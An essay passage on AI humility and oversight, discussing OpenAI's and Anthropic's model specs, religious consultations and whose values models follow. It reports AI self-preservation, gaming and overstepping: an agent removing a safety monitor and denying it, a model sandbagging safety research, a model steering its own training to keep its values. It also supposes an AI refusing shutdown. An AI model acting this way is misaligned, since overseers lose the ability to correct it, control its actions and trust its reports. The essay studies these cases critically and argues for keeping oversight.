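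The new Spec also contains guidance on human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In one example, a user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering it immediately would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give that request too much weight, so GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception. The Daoist superintelligence would privately decide what someone "really" wants, which, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), undermines human agency.

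Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and regrets that OpenAI removed a section headed "love humanity" as if the change were only stylistic. His worry is reasonable, since a model that obeys people without caring about them will behave only as well as the people it obeys. But a model that loves humanity may decide that it knows what humanity needs. OpenAI had already said in March that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one it wanted its models to pursue autonomously.

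Schwitzgebel proposed that an AI consult many parties, whereas both companies require it to yield to particular ones, above all to themselves. A model could yield without any humility, just as an arrogant soldier can follow orders. A humble AI might also consult widely and then refuse to be switched off because most of those it asked agreed with it.

### Whether the traits hold in behaviour

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as the rulebook is called. A week before publishing the new version, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

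To strengthen such traits, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. This followed discussions between the company's staff and scholars of neuroscience and character formation about how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest, and that misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company gave no figures and does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder rather than from pausing to think. Either would be useful, but if the improvement came from pausing, the wording of the reminder may matter little.

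A model can also have scruples without being humble about them. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects cases in which models show signs of scheming, but from apparently good motives. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sandbagged safety research, meaning it did worse work than it could have. A model that objects to a task could refuse openly. If it does the work badly without saying so, people cannot answer its objection or learn from it.

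Two other models reasoned about their own training. Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 concluded that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. A developer would want that conclusion, but GLM-5.3 reached it by predicting how its conduct would affect future training, and it might have resisted if its prediction had been different.

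These cases make it hard to tell whether a model is humble or only acting humble. A model trained on human writing can easily produce the sentence "I may be wrong", so the sentence is poor evidence of humility. It would be better evidence if a model accepted correction when it was confident, had something to lose and did not suspect a test. In the Spec, OpenAI tries to address the last condition by requiring GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation. Tests would be more informative if models followed this principle, but a model that only pretended to follow the others could ignore this one too.

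### Humility that prevents needed action

Schwitzgebel's small steps suit a reform of the tax system better than an emergency. Suppose an AI system monitoring a hospital ward at night finds that a pump is giving a patient ten times the prescribed dose, and nobody answers its alarm. If it waits for approval, the patient may die. It should reset the pump to the prescribed dose, which a doctor has already approved, but it should not choose a different drug. How much an AI needs to consult people should depend on whether they can undo its actions and on what would happen while it waited.

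Accepting correction is harder to justify when the AI is right. In an invented example, an AI is confident enough to resist its overseers in 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. Resisting saves 10 units of value each time the AI is right and loses 1,000 each time it is wrong. Resisting in all 100 cases would therefore save 950 units and lose 5,000, so the AI should yield every time, even though its overseers are wrong in 95 cases. Resistance would be worthwhile only if the AI were right more than about 99 per cent of the time, and nobody can yet measure an AI's judgement that precisely. The result would be different if the overseers' mistakes were as harmful as the AI's.

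This supports prioritizing oversight, as Askell and colleagues do, in what they call the current period of development. It also suggests that the period should end when there is good evidence of reliability, Carlsmith's condition for trust.

The overseers may also have bad intentions. Both companies limit the duty to legitimate or properly authorised oversight, so the model would not have to obey someone who stole it. But the model then has to judge which overseers are legitimate, and the duty exists because the model's judgement may be wrong.

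### The meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic asked outsiders for help with these questions, and on 30 and 31 March 2026 fifteen Christian scholars met its staff in San Francisco. One of them, Greg Cootsona, recalls in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens* that someone said towards the end, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." The scholars also heard about conflicting advice on how Claude should answer a user in despair. A Catholic had wanted Claude to remind the person that they were a child of God and could repent. A Buddhist had answered that the problem was attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone suggested training Claude to integrate the two views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

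Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i faith, attended a two-day meeting in April with rabbis, Buddhist teachers, technologists and investors. In *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, Nicholas (2026) writes that they discussed what it means for a human being to flourish and whether religious traditions could help train a model to reduce loneliness. One participant described telling Claude to take all the time it needed. The room went quiet at Claude's reply, which expressed something like gratitude for being allowed simply to be.

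The silence is better evidence about the listeners than about Claude, since human writing contains many grateful replies to kind remarks. Nicholas also has an interest in the subject as an investor, and she calls the meeting a signal of where the opportunity lies. Her account covers how people should live with AI, but not whether Anthropic should build it more slowly. The meeting she describes therefore had more to do with Claude's character than with the company's restraint.

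### Who chose the values

Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* quotes Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part in the March talks. He found the company sincere but recalls that participants were unsure what anyone would do with the information. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, worries that religious language can help leaders inspire obedience. She also thinks it may be more useful to judge companies' actions and incentives than to work out whether they are sincere. That applies even if Green is right, because a sincere company can listen to everyone and still make every decision itself.

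Leo XIV objected that alignment leaves open whose values a model follows. OpenAI answers that its models should follow a chain of command, within limits, because otherwise the company would be making very broad moral judgments. Users get a good deal of freedom, but the company still sets the limits and the chain of command. Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition, yet its staff choose which advice to use. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but complains that the document leaves open who may amend it.

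The companies could begin by sharing control of the passages on oversight. Each company now writes the text that requires its model to accept the company's decisions. If an outside body had to approve changes to those passages, a company could not quietly widen its authority over a model that millions of people use. The companies could also publish the advice they rejected and explain why, so that people like Cootsona and Nicholas could find out whether their visits had changed anything.
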